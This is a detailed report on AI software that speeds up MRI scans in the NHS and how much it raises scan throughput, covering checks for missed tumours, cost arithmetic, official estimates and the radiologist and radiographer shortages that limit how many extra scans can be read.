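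Mai and colleagues list false repeated outlines, caused by movement absent from the network's training data, among the software's common failures. But a patient has less time to move during a shorter scan, and readers in the emergency study found less blurring and ghosting from movement on the fast images. The liver moves with every breath, so a scan short enough for one comfortable breath-hold may well give a better picture than a longer one.

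AI software that speeds up MRI scans can also affect how well other AI software reads them. Ursprung and colleagues found that programs trained to detect prostate cancer on conventional images did worse on AI-reconstructed ones. A trust that plans to use both should test them together, on images from its own scanners. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) cites theoretical work suggesting that false features can appear even in scans like those a network was trained on.

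### Regulation and checks in hospitals

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI acceleration software in the UK as a medical device, generally as part of the scanner. The maker needs evidence that the software works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and an independent body must assess the maker's documents and quality system. The rules don't require a trial that compares diagnoses with biopsy results, and a maker can rely partly on published studies and data from similar products.

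Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to monitor them more actively after sale and report most serious incidents within 15 days. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare. It has worked with regulators in the US and Canada on principles for approving planned updates to AI products in advance. These principles matter for acceleration software because an update can change how every later scan looks.

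NICE can assess whether a technology is worth using in the NHS. Its draft guidance on prostate MRI, which National Health Executive reported in October, covers software that helps detect cancer, so it doesn't establish whether faster scans show as many cancers as slower ones.

Hospital physicists test scanners when they arrive and at intervals afterwards. They usually scan a phantom, a container holding shapes of known size, and measure noise, sharpness and distortion. AI makes the results harder to interpret because a network can make the background look less noisy without making a faint object easier to detect, and it may process simple plastic shapes quite differently from a patient's tissue.

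A more demanding test would add a faint artificial tumour to the raw data from real scans and check whether it still appears in the reconstructed image. Antun and colleagues did a similar test with playing-card symbols. Physicists could also use a model observer, a computer program that measures how detectable a particular lesion is. Researchers already use model observers in other kinds of imaging, but none of the 263 brain studies reviewed by Mai and colleagues used one.

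| Check | Would it catch a missed small tumour? |
|---|---|
| Average similarity score | No, the tumour is too small to change the average much |
| Standard phantom test | Probably not, unless the phantom contains something as small and faint |
| Radiologist's rating of the accelerated image | No, if the tissue looks normal |
| Artificial tumour added to raw data | Yes, for tumours similar to the ones tested |
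| Standard and accelerated scans of the same patient | Yes, if the standard scan shows the tumour |
| Biopsy | Only if the patient still has one and the needle reaches the tumour |
| Incident report | Only after someone realises that the scan was wrong |
| Review of cancers found after a clear scan | Yes, but perhaps years later |

Departments could do the paired scans on a small sample of patients when they install the software and after each major update. A few dozen pairs would reveal a serious fault, though not an error that affects one patient in a thousand.

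Reviewing cancers found after a clear scan could detect rarer errors if many trusts pooled their cases. The trusts would need to record each scan's software version and acceleration factor. They would also need the raw data to tell whether the network had removed the tumour or the scanner had never picked it up, but hospitals don't normally keep raw data for long.

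## How shorter scans become more appointments

A department that installs AI software to shorten its scans can scan more people only if it also shortens its appointment slots and fills the extra ones. If it keeps booking one patient every half hour, it scans the same number of people as before, with longer gaps between them.

### The arithmetic of a slot

The software can't speed up every part of an appointment. The radiographer has to check the patient for metal, help them onto the table, position the coil and sometimes put in a needle for the dye. Afterwards, the patient gets off the table and staff prepare the room for the next patient.

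Suppose all this takes 10 minutes of a 30-minute slot and the scanner measures for the other 20. If the software cuts the measuring by a third, each patient needs 23 minutes 20 seconds and the scanner can take 29% more patients. If the whole slot had shrunk by a third, it could have taken 50% more. The general formula is:

extra patients = 1 ÷ (1 − m × c) − 1

Here m is the share of the slot spent measuring and c is the cut in measuring time. If measuring takes half the slot, cutting measuring time by a third allows 20% more patients. In July 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care gave the House of Lords almost the same figures. It said early evidence showed scans 30% to 35% shorter and an overall efficiency gain of 20%, provided that hospitals also followed best practice in booking.

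Departments usually lose a little more to rounding, because they book in convenient units such as five minutes. A 12-hour day holds 24 patients with 30-minute slots and 28 with 25-minute slots, an increase of 17%. Departments may also be able to shorten only some examinations. If half of those 24 patients can have 20-minute slots and the rest still need 30 minutes, the department frees two hours, enough for four more 30-minute appointments.

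### The North West programme

The most detailed evidence from the NHS comes from North West England, one of two regions where the NHS began buying acceleration software in December 2021. The region received about £5.1 million for 47 scanners, with the aim of scanning at least 10% more patients on each. Jackson and Hutton report on 27 of these scanners, at 12 trusts. They worked in the medical physics group at the Christie, a specialist cancer trust in Manchester, which helped those trusts introduce the software.

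#### How the team shortened the slots

The physicists first asked each department for the average number of patients referred for each type of examination per month, the slot length for each, and the time the scanner spent measuring. They used these figures to decide where to start. A common examination with a slot much longer than its scan was a good candidate, particularly if the software was likely to work well on that part of the body.

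They then scanned each healthy volunteer with the hospital's usual sequences and faster versions of them. The sessions lasted three to eight hours, with at least two physicists present. Radiologists, or radiographers trained to report images, compared the results. A faster sequence replaced the old one if it resisted artefacts and its images were at least as good. In some cases, a few patients had both versions as a further check. The reviews continued after the new sequences were in routine use.

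Testing on patients instead would have meant extra scans for hundreds of people, and Jackson and Hutton thought it would take far too long. But healthy volunteers have no tumours, so these sessions could show whether the images looked good, though not whether the software preserved signs of disease.

Each department then decided for itself whether to shorten its slots.

#### What the team estimated

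Jackson and Hutton multiplied the minutes cut from each slot by the number of patients referred for that examination, then divided the total by 30 to get the number of half-hour slots gained. For example, a department that does 90 knee scans a month and cuts ten minutes from each gains 900 minutes, or 30 slots.

For the 18 scanners with AI, this came to 16,040 extra half-hour slots a year, or about 890 per scanner. Fifteen of the 18 had reliable figures from before the software was installed, and their estimated throughput rose by an average of 18.8%, well above the target. The three without reliable earlier figures were at Blackpool, where the trust had been replacing scanners and sending many patients elsewhere.

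These estimates of freed time assume that referrals stay at the old level and that the department can use every minute it saves. Jackson and Hutton chose this method because hospital records mix the effect of the software with many other changes. A scanner may break down, or a department may move patients between machines or start a service for people with pacemakers, who need longer slots. Hospitals were also dropping the extra cleaning time they had added during the Covid-19 pandemic, which would have raised throughput with or without AI.

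They did find two scanners in Manchester with services stable enough for a comparison, and checked five months of records.

| Scanner | Estimated extra half-hour slots per month | Recorded extra patients per month |
|---|---|---|
| North Manchester General, an acute hospital | 53 | 59 |
| Withington, an outpatient diagnostic centre | 82.5 | 126 |

Both scanners did better than the estimate. Withington probably did so because many outpatient examinations, such as those of knees and lower backs, take less than half an hour. If 126 patients shared the 82.5 half-hour slots, or 2,475 minutes, each had a little under 20 minutes.

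This is encouraging, but it covers only two of 27 scanners, and the team that did the work also chose the scanners and judged the results. There is no sign of commercial influence. Jackson and Hutton are the contacts for the group that produced IPEM's guidance for hospitals, *MR Advanced Acceleration Technology Task and Finish Group*, and the group's members declare that they receive no funding from scanner makers.

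#### Scanners that gained little or nothing

On the nine scanners that received only older, non-AI methods, the gain ranged from modest to none. One department that had only compressed sensing gained an estimated 4.8%. At Royal Bolton Hospital, the team spent eight days outside working hours adjusting the sequences and put some faster ones into use. They could not shorten any appointment slots, which were already among the shortest in the region, so the hospital scans no more patients than before, although each spends less time in the scanner.

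AI doesn't guarantee shorter slots. The Christie had a scanner with AI that was much faster than before, but kept the old slot lengths so it could fit in ward patients more flexibly. Jackson and Hutton left this scanner out of their analysis, partly because it already had some of its software before the programme began. If they had included it with a gain of zero, the average gain would have been about 17.6% instead of 18.8%. The difference is small, but in a national rollout many hospitals could make the same choice. They would have good reason to, because ward patients often arrive late or need more help, and a department that fills every minute with outpatients has no room for them.

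#### What it cost

The AI upgrades to the 18 scanners cost £2.74 million, of which £1.67 million was for licences and the rest for two hardware refreshes. NHS England put the average price of sending a patient to a private provider at £116.80, so 16,040 scans a year would cost £1.87 million. On that basis, the upgrades paid for themselves in under 18 months, and the licences alone in about 11.

But the NHS avoids that cost only if it would otherwise have paid for those scans. If a hospital gives the new slots to people who would otherwise have waited longer, they are scanned sooner but the NHS saves no money. The £2.74 million also excludes the physicists' time, which the trusts' existing contracts with the Christie covered. Jackson and Hutton describe that time as significant but did not record it. The scanner time spent on volunteers was a smaller problem, since shorter slots made up for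 it within three months.

The whole programme was worse value than its AI part because it also paid for the disappointing non-AI software. If none of the region's other 29 scanners had gained anything, the full £5.1 million would have taken about two years and nine months to recover. The true time is probably shorter, because some of the 29 were at trusts outside the analysis and may have done well.

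Buying more scanners would probably have cost more. Jackson and Hutton calculated that the region would have needed three extra machines, also fitted with AI, to provide the same number of slots. They put the capital cost at £2.4 million or more, excluding the staff to run them. That is more than the £1.67 million for licences, but less than the £2.74 million that includes the two refreshed scanners.

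### Results from other hospitals

NHS Humber Health Partnership, which runs hospitals in Hull, Grimsby and Scunthorpe, reports larger gains from GE's AI software. Staff have cut routine head scans from 30 minutes to 20 and prostate scans from 45 to 30. They used to see 21 patients in a 12-hour day of routine lower-back scans and can now see 31.

That is 48% more patients, or one every 23 minutes instead of every 34. A day of only routine back scans is close to a best case, because every patient has the same short examination. The trust group gives no figure for its whole workload, which includes emergencies and complicated scans.

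According to RAD Magazine, the private company InHealth reports a similar cut at the community diagnostic centre in Fitzrovia, where most of its patients now have 30-minute appointments instead of 45-minute ones. If all of them did, the centre could see 50% more people in the same hours.

The private hospital group Spire Healthcare reports that AI halved the length of some of its scans, but the overall number of scans per hour rose only from 1.9 to 2.3, or 21%. The average patient therefore took up about 26 minutes of scanner time instead of 32. The increase is close to the 18.8% in the North West, even though Spire treats few emergencies. Gains of around a fifth seem more realistic for a mixed workload than the 48% from Hull.

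The software's effect is harder to judge when it comes with a new scanner. CUH's *New MRI scanner is UK first* describes an AI scanner at Addenbrooke's hospital in Cambridge that has shortened examinations. But the scanner also has a magnet twice as strong as that of the 11-year-old machine it replaced, and a stronger magnet gives more signal, which can itself allow faster scanning.

#### Patients who could not manage a longer scan

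Staff in the Humber hospitals have noticed that fewer children need a general anaesthetic for a scan. Movement spoils the images, so children who couldn't keep still used to face a long time in the scanner, unclear images or an anaesthetic. Some people with claustrophobia or learning disabilities who couldn't tolerate a scan before can now get through one.

Jackson and Hutton heard similar accounts in the North West. Confused patients completed more of their examinations, and people who had dreaded MRI said they would no longer worry about it. Shorter scans also made it easier to stay within the time limits for some implants, such as nerve stimulators.

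Neither source includes a count of these patients, so the size of the effect is unknown. The benefit is still real, but throughput figures largely do not capture it. A child scanned awake and a child scanned under anaesthetic each count as one scan, although the second needs more staff and faces more risk. An abandoned scan also uses up a slot without giving the doctor an answer, so hospitals gain when these patients complete their scans, even if the appointment slots stay the same.

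### Filling the slots

A shorter slot is useful only if the patient attends. On a scanner with 24 slots a day, a missed-appointment rate of 6% wastes about one and a half slots a day.

Imperial College Healthcare, a London trust, tested evening scanning for six months. The Independent's *NHS pilot scheme reduces MRI waiting lists* reports that 1.1% of patients missed their appointments, compared with a typical 5% to 7%. On a scanner with 24 daily slots, that difference would allow about 1.2 more scans a day without any AI acceleration. People who agree to an evening appointment may be more reliable than average, so a trust shouldn't expect the same result across its whole list.

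The hospital scanned 1,356 extra patients during the trial, a rate of about 2,700 a year. That is three times the estimated yearly gain from AI on an average North West scanner, though the trial may have used more than one machine. The trial also required staff to work evenings. Senior radiographers supported junior staff remotely, so the hospital needed fewer experienced staff on site.

Longer hours have added capacity nationally too. In slides from a February 2026 event, Convenzis' *NHS Radiology Conference* (2026), NHS England officials James Dennis and Sheila Black reported that the weekly hours available on MRI scanners rose by 7% between 2024 and 2025, partly because there were more scanners. Their checklist for trusts has separate items for using the acceleration software fully and for having enough booking staff to fill every slot.

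Some capacity is going unused. According to the same talk, imaging at community diagnostic centres was 15% below plan for the year to January 2026, and the UK government admitted in its cancer plan that some centres were not productive enough. A centre that can't fill or staff its current slots will gain little from more of them.

### From two regions to a national rollout

The NHS bought the first software as part of its recovery from the pandemic. RAD Magazine's *Novel MR acceleration methods* explains that the software appealed because trusts could scan more people without buying more scanners or hiring more staff. By May 2024 the NHS had upgraded 216 scanners in 80 trusts.

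The March 2024 Budget promised further MRI upgrades, to be funded from a £3.4 billion investment in NHS technology. A government press release, carried in Wired-Gov's *Community Diagnostic Centres deliver more than 7 million checks*, described them as 100 "new AI-fitted MRI scanners" that would help 130,000 patients a year. That figure only makes sense for upgrades, because 100 additional scanners working at the rate the government assumed would scan about 840,000 people a year.

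Stephenson explained the calculation in May 2024. The NHS expected each upgraded scanner to do 3.71 more scans a day, on top of an average of 24. That comes to 26 extra scans a week and 1,300 a year for each scanner, or 130,000 a year across 100 scanners. The figures imply that each scanner runs 12 hours a day, seven days a week, for 50 weeks a year.

Cutting the average slot from 30 minutes to 26 would fit in 3.71 more patients, so the assumed saving per patient is modest. The assumed opening hours are more optimistic, because 24 scans a day comes to 8,400 a year per machine, well above the NHS average of about 7,300 MRI scans. The North West scanners seem to have done far fewer. If 890 extra slots were an increase of about 18.8%, the typical machine had been doing roughly 4,700 scans a year, or 13 a day. This lower starting volume is why the North West gained fewer scans per machine than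 the government expected, despite a larger percentage increase.

The two Manchester scanners differ in the same way. The government's estimate of 1,300 a year is about 108 a month, which is near the 126 recorded at the outpatient centre but almost twice the 59 at the acute hospital. The estimate may be fair for diagnostic centres that open every day, but it looks too high for busy general hospitals.

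Dennis and Black put the cost of software for "a further 171 MRI scanners" at £13.9 million over four years, or about £81,000 each. In the North West, licences cost about £93,000 per scanner. A national rollout also needs people to adjust the sequences. Trusts can copy faster sequences between scanners from the same maker, and three trusts in the North West had already done so. Jackson and Hutton did not try to transfer sequences between trusts, however, because local practice differed too much. IPEM's group found no standard way to introduce the software across all makers and types of scan, so other regions will have to repeat much of the North West's work.

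### Do the government's figures agree?

Official estimates of what the software achieves have changed several times.

| Source | Stated gain | Scanners | Extra scans | Per scanner per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Hutton | 18.8% | 18 | 16,040 half-hour slots a year | 890 |
| Stephenson, May 2024 | 3.71 on top of 24 a day (15.5%) | 100 | 130,000 a year | 1,300 |
| Department of Health and Social Care, July 2025 | 20% | 216 | about 120,000 a year | 556 |
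| UK government, February 2026 | not given | not given | 154,000 "to March 2029" | not given |
| Department of Health and Social Care, November 2026 | 14% | 54% of compatible scanners | up to 162,000 a year at full rollout | not given |

The estimates from 2024 and 2025 conflict. At 1,300 extra scans each, the 216 scanners upgraded by May 2024 would provide about 281,000 more scans a year, over twice the 120,000 that the department gave for what seem to be the same machines. The department's figure works out to 556 extra scans per scanner. If that were a 20% gain, each scanner would have been doing only about 2,800 scans a year, or eight a day, which is implausibly low. The department may have allowed for hospitals that never shortened their appointment slots, or its figure may refer to a different group of scanners.

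#### What the 162,000 counts

The Department of Health and Social Care did not say in November whether the 162,000 extra checks a year included those on scanners that already had the software.

To test the two readings, it helps to know how many scanners are involved. The NHS had upgraded 216 by 2024, and if it had added none since, 54% would mean that 400 scanners are compatible. At the other extreme, every scanner could be compatible. Full Fact's *Gov Tracker* (2026) reports that NHS England expected to have 680 MRI scanners in March 2026, and 54% of those is 367. So the software is probably on somewhere between 216 and 367 scanners, with another 184 to 313 still to get it. (The 171 upgrades in the February slides must overlap with the earlier 216. Adding them gives 387, which would be 54% of 717 scanners, more than the NHS expected to have.)

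If the 162,000 extra scans were spread across every compatible scanner, each would gain between about 240 and 405 scans a year. For that to be a 14% increase, a typical scanner would have to do fewer than 3,000 scans a year. Hospital scanners actually do far more than that, so the 162,000 figure can't cover every compatible scanner.

The figures fit much better if the 162,000 covers only the scanners still waiting for the software. Each would then gain about 520 to 880 scans a year. On a scanner as busy as those in the North West, 14% is about 660 scans, which is within that range. The total of 154,000 in February's cancer plan also supports this reading, since it described capacity that the software would add by March 2029. But the plan did not say whether that was a yearly figure or the total over three years, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

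The 2024 estimate still doesn't fit. At 1,300 scans each, the remaining scanners would provide at least 239,000 more a year. The government appears to have lowered its expectations for each machine, which is reasonable given what happened in the North West.

#### Where the 14% comes from

The department gave no source or method for the 14%. The figure is lower than the 15.5% implied by the 2024 estimate, the 18.8% in the North West and the 20% that the department gave in 2025. It is still believable, because the average would be about 14% if a quarter of upgraded scanners gained nothing because hospitals kept their old slots, and the rest gained 18.8%. A different mix of patients could also explain the lower figure.

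It is unclear whether the 14% figure comes from hospital records or from slot lengths. Jackson and Hutton advised against measuring the gain directly from hospital records or the monthly return on waiting times, because too many other things change at once. If NHS England used either source, the 14% could include the effect of longer hours or better booking. If it used slot lengths, the figure shows how many more patients hospitals could scan, rather than how many more they did scan.

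The 54% figure also doesn't measure how many hospitals have changed their booking, because the department counts scanners with the software installed. The Christie's machine would count even though its slots stayed the same. Coverage can also vary within a trust. James Paget's *Freedom of Information Request*, a reply from a trust in Norfolk, lists AI software on two of its three MRI scanners, none of them more than ten years old.

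#### How much difference it makes

The NHS did about 5 million MRI scans in 2025/26, so 162,000 more would be an increase of about 3%. The number grew by about 350,000 a year over the previous two years, so completing the rollout would cover five or six months of growth. The gain is worth the price of the software, but it would happen only once.

The software can explain only a small part of the recent rise in scanning. The NHS had already upgraded 216 scanners by May 2024, so much of their benefit was already in the figures when the two-year comparison began. If 54% means 367 machines, at most about 150 more scanners had the software by 2026. Even if each did the national average of 7,300 scans a year and gained the full 14%, they would add about 154,000 scans a year, or a little over a fifth of the 700,000 extra MRI scans. Hospitals that upgraded early but were slow to shorten their appointment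 slots could add to that number. The remaining increase must have come mainly from more scanners, longer hours and private providers.

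## Who reads the extra scans

A scan doesn't help a patient until someone has written the report. The Department of Health and Social Care said in November that the extra scans were supporting earlier cancer diagnosis and faster treatment. Both depend on radiologists, whose numbers are growing more slowly than the number of scans.

Suppose a hospital scans 100 people each working day and its radiologists report 100 scans a day. It then gets another scanner and scans 110 people a day. The backlog grows by ten scans a day, so after a year of 260 working days 2,600 scans are waiting, or 26 days' work for the radiologists. By then, new patients have their scan sooner but wait more than five weeks for the result. The hospital's six-week figures still improve, because they cover only the wait for the scan.

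The delay mainly affects routine patients, because radiologists read urgent scans first. A&E patients now account for 34% of CT scans in England, up from 25% in 2018/19, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. One clinical director (the radiologist in charge of a department) told the college that the department had doubled its scanning capacity but had three fewer radiologists than five years earlier.

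### How long results take

NHS England's target is that no report should take more than four weeks. In 2025, 940,900 results in England took over a month, roughly one in 50 of all imaging tests, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *NHS spent record £1.4bn on short-term fixes to radiologist shortage*. The share was higher for complex scans, which are mostly CT and MRI. The college counted nearly half a million late reports on complex scans in 2024/25, between 3% and 4% of the total for that category.

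The number of late results was 994,633 in 2024, so it fell by 5% while the number of scans rose. Nationally, the extra scanning has not made the longest delays more common, although the NHS has spent heavily on outside help to keep up. The four-week target is also too loose for suspected cancer. If a man's prostate MRI takes 27 days to report, it meets the target, but he has almost no chance of a biopsy and a diagnosis within the 28-day standard.

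The harm done by late reports is harder to measure. In the census, 79% of clinical directors knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by staff shortages. Most of them said this had happened to a few or some patients, and 10% said many. The answers show how widespread the problem is among departments, but not how many patients were affected.

### How many radiologists are missing

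The college began surveying the clinical directors of every UK radiology department in September 2025, and all of them replied. It calculates that the UK is short of 2,313 full-time-equivalent consultants, a shortfall of 32%, and that England's shortfall is 33%.

The Royal College of Radiologists defines the shortfall as the extra consultants needed to provide safe and effective care within contracted hours, given the size of the population. The 32% is a share of the roughly 7,200 consultants the UK would need. It has about 4,860, counting temporary staff, so it would need 48% more. The college has refined its method over the years, so part of the rise from 29% in 2024 may be due to changes in the calculation.

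Clinical directors estimate that their own staff read 62% of CT scans and 66% of MRI scans within contracted hours. Outside companies and staff on overtime read the rest. The shortfall of a third includes the permanent consultants needed to take over that work, so it does not mean that a third of scans go unread.

The college represents radiologists, and the clinical directors who fill in the census are asking for more colleagues, so both have an interest in a high figure. A comparison with the European Union also shows a large gap, though a smaller one. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, including those in training, while the EU average is 12.7. The UK would need 23% more radiologists to reach that average, which is about half the increase the college wants.

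The most quoted comparison in the census is between demand for complex imaging, which grew by 9% in England in 2024/25, and the consultant workforce, which grew by 4.3% across the UK between 2024 and 2025. The difference in area matters little, because the Royal College of Radiologists' *The state of the diagnostic imaging and cancer workforce in England* gives 4.2% for England alone. But 2024/25 was an unusually busy year. Over five years, complex scans grew by 5.9% a year and consultants by 3.9%. CT and MRI together grew by 14.4% over the two years to March 2026, so if they grew by about 9% in the first year, growth slowed to about 5% in the second.

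#### What the extra scans need

A full-time consultant works about 42 hours a week for 42 weeks a year and spends 48% of that time reporting, which comes to about 850 hours a year. If each CT or MRI scan takes 10 to 15 minutes to report, the 1.75 million scans that the NHS in England added in two years would require roughly 340 to 520 more consultants. The whole UK gained about 370 over roughly the same period.

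AI acceleration software adds much less work. The government expects a full rollout to produce 162,000 extra scans a year, which would need only 30 to 50 consultants to read them. This would be a small problem on its own, but it adds to an existing shortage.

The shortage is also uneven, at 22% in London and 43% in the North East. Small acute hospitals have a larger shortage of consultants (43%) than teaching hospitals (30%). In small and medium acute hospitals, the number of permanent consultants fell by an average of 1.4% a year over five years. A new scanner is more likely to produce a backlog of unread scans where the shortage is worse, unless the trust can send them elsewhere to be read.

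### Paying for extra reports

UK radiology departments spent £362 million in 2025 on reports that their staff could not fit into normal hours, up 11% in a year. They spent £241 million of this on outsourcing to private companies and the rest on overtime and short-term locums. England's share of the total was £315 million.

The Royal College of Radiologists says £362 million would pay the salaries of 3,033 consultants, more than the whole shortfall. The comparison is a little unfair, because there are not 3,000 spare consultants to hire, but outsourcing still looks expensive. England spent £210 million on it in 2025. If companies read about 27% of its 13.6 million CT and MRI scans, that is around £58 a scan, or less if some of the money went on X-rays. A consultant on the salary the college uses, about £119,000, could report 3,400 to 5,100 scans a year at the speeds assumed above. That is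 £23 to £35 a scan, and the consultant would still have half the week for other work. The cost of pensions and equipment would narrow the difference.

Some of the money goes back to the NHS's own doctors. The college estimates that three in ten NHS consultants also work part-time for teleradiology companies, which report scans remotely. Another 654 consultants work mainly for such companies, more than twice as many as five years ago. Outsourcing therefore adds some capacity, because radiologists work extra hours, but it also gives them a reason to leave NHS jobs.

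In the census, 86% of clinical directors were concerned about the quality of outsourced reports, and 90% about the extra work these create, such as rechecking. Some of this concern may come from mistrust. The college notes that doctors query outside reports more often regardless of who wrote them, and NHS radiologists wrote many of them. But outsourcing companies help to cover nights and sudden surges in demand, and the college accepts that they have a place.

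### Training and recruitment freezes

Many doctors want to become radiologists. There were 11 applicants for each training place in 2025, up from four in 2013. But training takes almost six years on average, and trusts in England don't always accept the places they are offered because they have to pay half the annual cost of each post.

Some newly qualified radiologists then struggle to find a job. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze at some point, twice as many as the year before. About half of these freezes were still in force and applied only to new posts, while others also stopped departments from replacing people who left. One radiologist finished the specialist exams in March 2025 but had no job until December, because trusts kept withdrawing funding for posts. A freeze holds down the permanent wage bill, but the scans still need reports, and the department may pay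 a company to write them.

The college wants trusts to lift the freezes and the NHS to fund more training places. It says that 10% more places would save £100 million and close half the UK shortfall after ten years. The extra trainees could not close that much of the shortfall alone. The UK has 2,137 radiologists in training, so about 370 should finish each year, and 10% more places would add 37 a year. Only those who start in the first four years or so would finish within ten, adding about 150 consultants. The college's modelling also assumes that productivity rises by 1.9% a year, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

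In its summary for England, the college claims a far larger effect from the same 10% increase, a 90% cut in the shortfall. England accounts for 2,014 of the 2,313 missing consultants, so it is hard to see how both figures can be right.

National funding can make a specialty grow faster. After the NHS set out to offer clot removal for strokes around the clock, the number of consultants who specialise in the procedure grew by 8.6% a year, about twice the rate for radiology as a whole.

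Fewer scans would help too. The college thinks doctors order too many scans that don't benefit the patient, particularly in A&E, where the number of CT scans doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24 even though attendances per person were stable. It wants every trust to have software that advises doctors on which scan to request, if any. It also wants the NHS to work out how much reporting each new clinical guideline will create before introducing it.

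The college welcomed the new scanners in November but pointed to the need for staff. The government's latest funding for reading images is £20 million for AI chest X-ray tools, which ministers expect to ease the pressure on radiology teams.

### Radiographers

The college's census covers doctors, but every new scanner also needs radiographers to run it, and longer opening hours require more of them. If two members of staff run each scanner, a community diagnostic centre that opens 12 hours a day, seven days a week, needs 168 staff hours a week for one machine. A full-time radiographer on a 37.5-hour contract is available for perhaps 30 hours a week after holidays, sickness and training, so that machine needs 5.6 full-time staff, compared with 2.7 for one that runs 40 hours a week. At the longer hours, the 107 scanners that went to diagnostic centres would need about 600 staff, some of whom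 could be assistants.

If one of those 5.6 posts is empty and nobody covers it, the scanner loses 15 hours a week, or about 1,500 appointments a year at two patients an hour. AI acceleration software gave the average North West scanner only 890 extra half-hour slots, so a single vacancy could cancel out the benefit.

Faster scanning doesn't reduce a radiographer's work for each patient either. Preparation and changeover take as long as before, and radiographers do both more times a day because slots are shorter.

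Radiographers who have trained to report images can do some of the reading. Radiologists still report almost all CT and MRI scans, so radiographers help mainly by reporting X-rays, which gives radiologists more time for the complex scans. In the census, 79% of departments had made more use of "skill mix" (sharing work between different kinds of staff) or administrative support in 2025. Of these, 70% said it had made them more productive, the highest share for any type of improvement. But a radiographer who moves to reporting is no longer available to run a scanner, so a department short of staff for both may only shift the shortage from reporting to scanning.

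### Can AI reading software close the gap?

To make up the shortfall from existing staff, AI software that looks for disease in scans would have to free the equivalent of 2,313 consultants out of about 4,860. That is 48% of their time, which is all the time they now spend reporting. A tool that cut reporting time by a fifth would free the equivalent of about 470 consultants, which would be very useful but would leave four fifths of the shortfall.

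Studies suggest that AI could save time. Dodsworth and Lawrence (2025), in *Curb your enthusiasm*, describe a review of 140 studies of AI in radiology. AI helped people interpret images faster in 13 of the 18 studies that measured this, and improved the detection of disease in 19 of 25. However, most studies tested the software in simulated work, without interruptions such as phone calls from A&E, and few followed patients after their scans were read. AI can also produce more false positives, and each one may lead to another scan for a radiologist to report.

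#### Prostate MRI

NICE decided to assess AI for prostate MRI because these scans take a long time to read and accuracy varies with the radiologist's expertise. In draft guidance in October, it backed five tools for two years: Pi (Prostate Intelligence), QP-Prostate, DeepHealth Prostate, AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR and ProstatID. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, the evidence collected in that time must cover accuracy in real hospitals, the number of biopsies, waits for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' workload and patient outcomes. NICE wants more research on two other tools, hProstate and mdProstate, before the NHS uses them.

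The guidance was still a draft in early December. Adrian Hayter, NICE's chief medical officer, said in Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) that radiologists would still review both the scan and the AI's results before anyone made a decision about the patient. This limits how much time the tools can save, since the radiologist has to check the AI's results as well as the scan. The tools may help more with accuracy. NICE's committee thought they could help most in places without specialist expertise, which could include the small hospitals with the worst shortages.

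Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan* that a tool can be good at spotting suspicious areas without improving patients' outcomes. It could, for example, find more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm.

NHS England is already paying for a pilot of Pi at up to 15 hospitals. Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) describes a "one-day diagnostics" service, which Leeds planned to try in 2026. A diagnosis a month sooner seems likely only where patients now wait weeks for a report, and software that reads scans can't shorten the wait for a biopsy clinic.

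#### Chest X-rays

The NHS has more experience with AI for chest imaging. In July 2023 it launched a £21 million programme to bring such tools to 66 trusts in 12 imaging networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, covers ten of the networks and draws on 51 interviews, 57 observations of meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

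Hospitals were due to start using the tools in December 2023, but the first did not do so until May 2024. The software was working in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

Buying the software took much of the time. Each network received between four and nine bids, and some of the staff who judged them lacked confidence in their knowledge of AI. Companies sent large amounts of technical material but rarely adapted their bids to the hospitals' computer systems. Every network received queries from losing bidders, and some faced legal challenges. The networks could not sign contracts on behalf of their trusts, so in some networks each trust had to complete its own contract.

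Hospitals then had to connect the tools to their IT systems, get safety and data protection approval, and train staff. Ramsay and colleagues found that the heavy workload that made AI attractive also left staff with little time to introduce it, especially in winter. Good project managers, enthusiastic clinicians and advice from more experienced networks all helped.

The government now wants the tools in every trust by 2029, and half of trusts already have them. The deadline looks achievable, since 43 trusts introduced them in two years and later ones can learn from their experience. The benefit is less certain. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* says radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously". The average for all cases should be lower than the figure for the most complex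 ones even without AI, so this comparison does not show that the tools halved the time.

Faster X-ray reports could still help people with lung cancer, but these patients often need a CT scan next, which someone also has to report. Michelle Mitchell, the chief executive of Cancer Research UK, welcomed the money but said AI could speed up diagnosis only with enough staff and capacity.

#### What departments say

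Three quarters of UK radiology departments used some form of AI in 2025, but only one in five said it had reduced their workload. The table gives the census results for each use. The last three columns cover only the departments that had that kind of tool.

| Use of AI | Departments using it | Less work | No change | More work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
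| Acquiring images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Choosing which images to read first | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| Staff rotas | 13% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

AI tools that interpret images were about as likely to add work as to save it. One radiologist said AI slowed down acute stroke reporting because it was often wrong, and radiologists then had to explain why in their reports. Another used AI for prostate MRI and thought it probably helped, though it had taken a long time to set up.

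The figures for acquiring images are the most relevant to the scanner programme, because they include acceleration software. Twice as many departments said these tools had increased their workload as said they had reduced it. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that faster scanners produce more scans to report and more work for radiographers. If so, the software is working as intended, and the extra work comes from scanning more patients.

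These are clinical directors' opinions, not measurements of time. They also describe the year before the census, when some tools were too new to have made much difference, and AI has improved since. The survey is a fair guide to what departments had gained by late 2025, but not to what newer tools can do.

The large breast screening trial launched in November may provide better evidence. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but said it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

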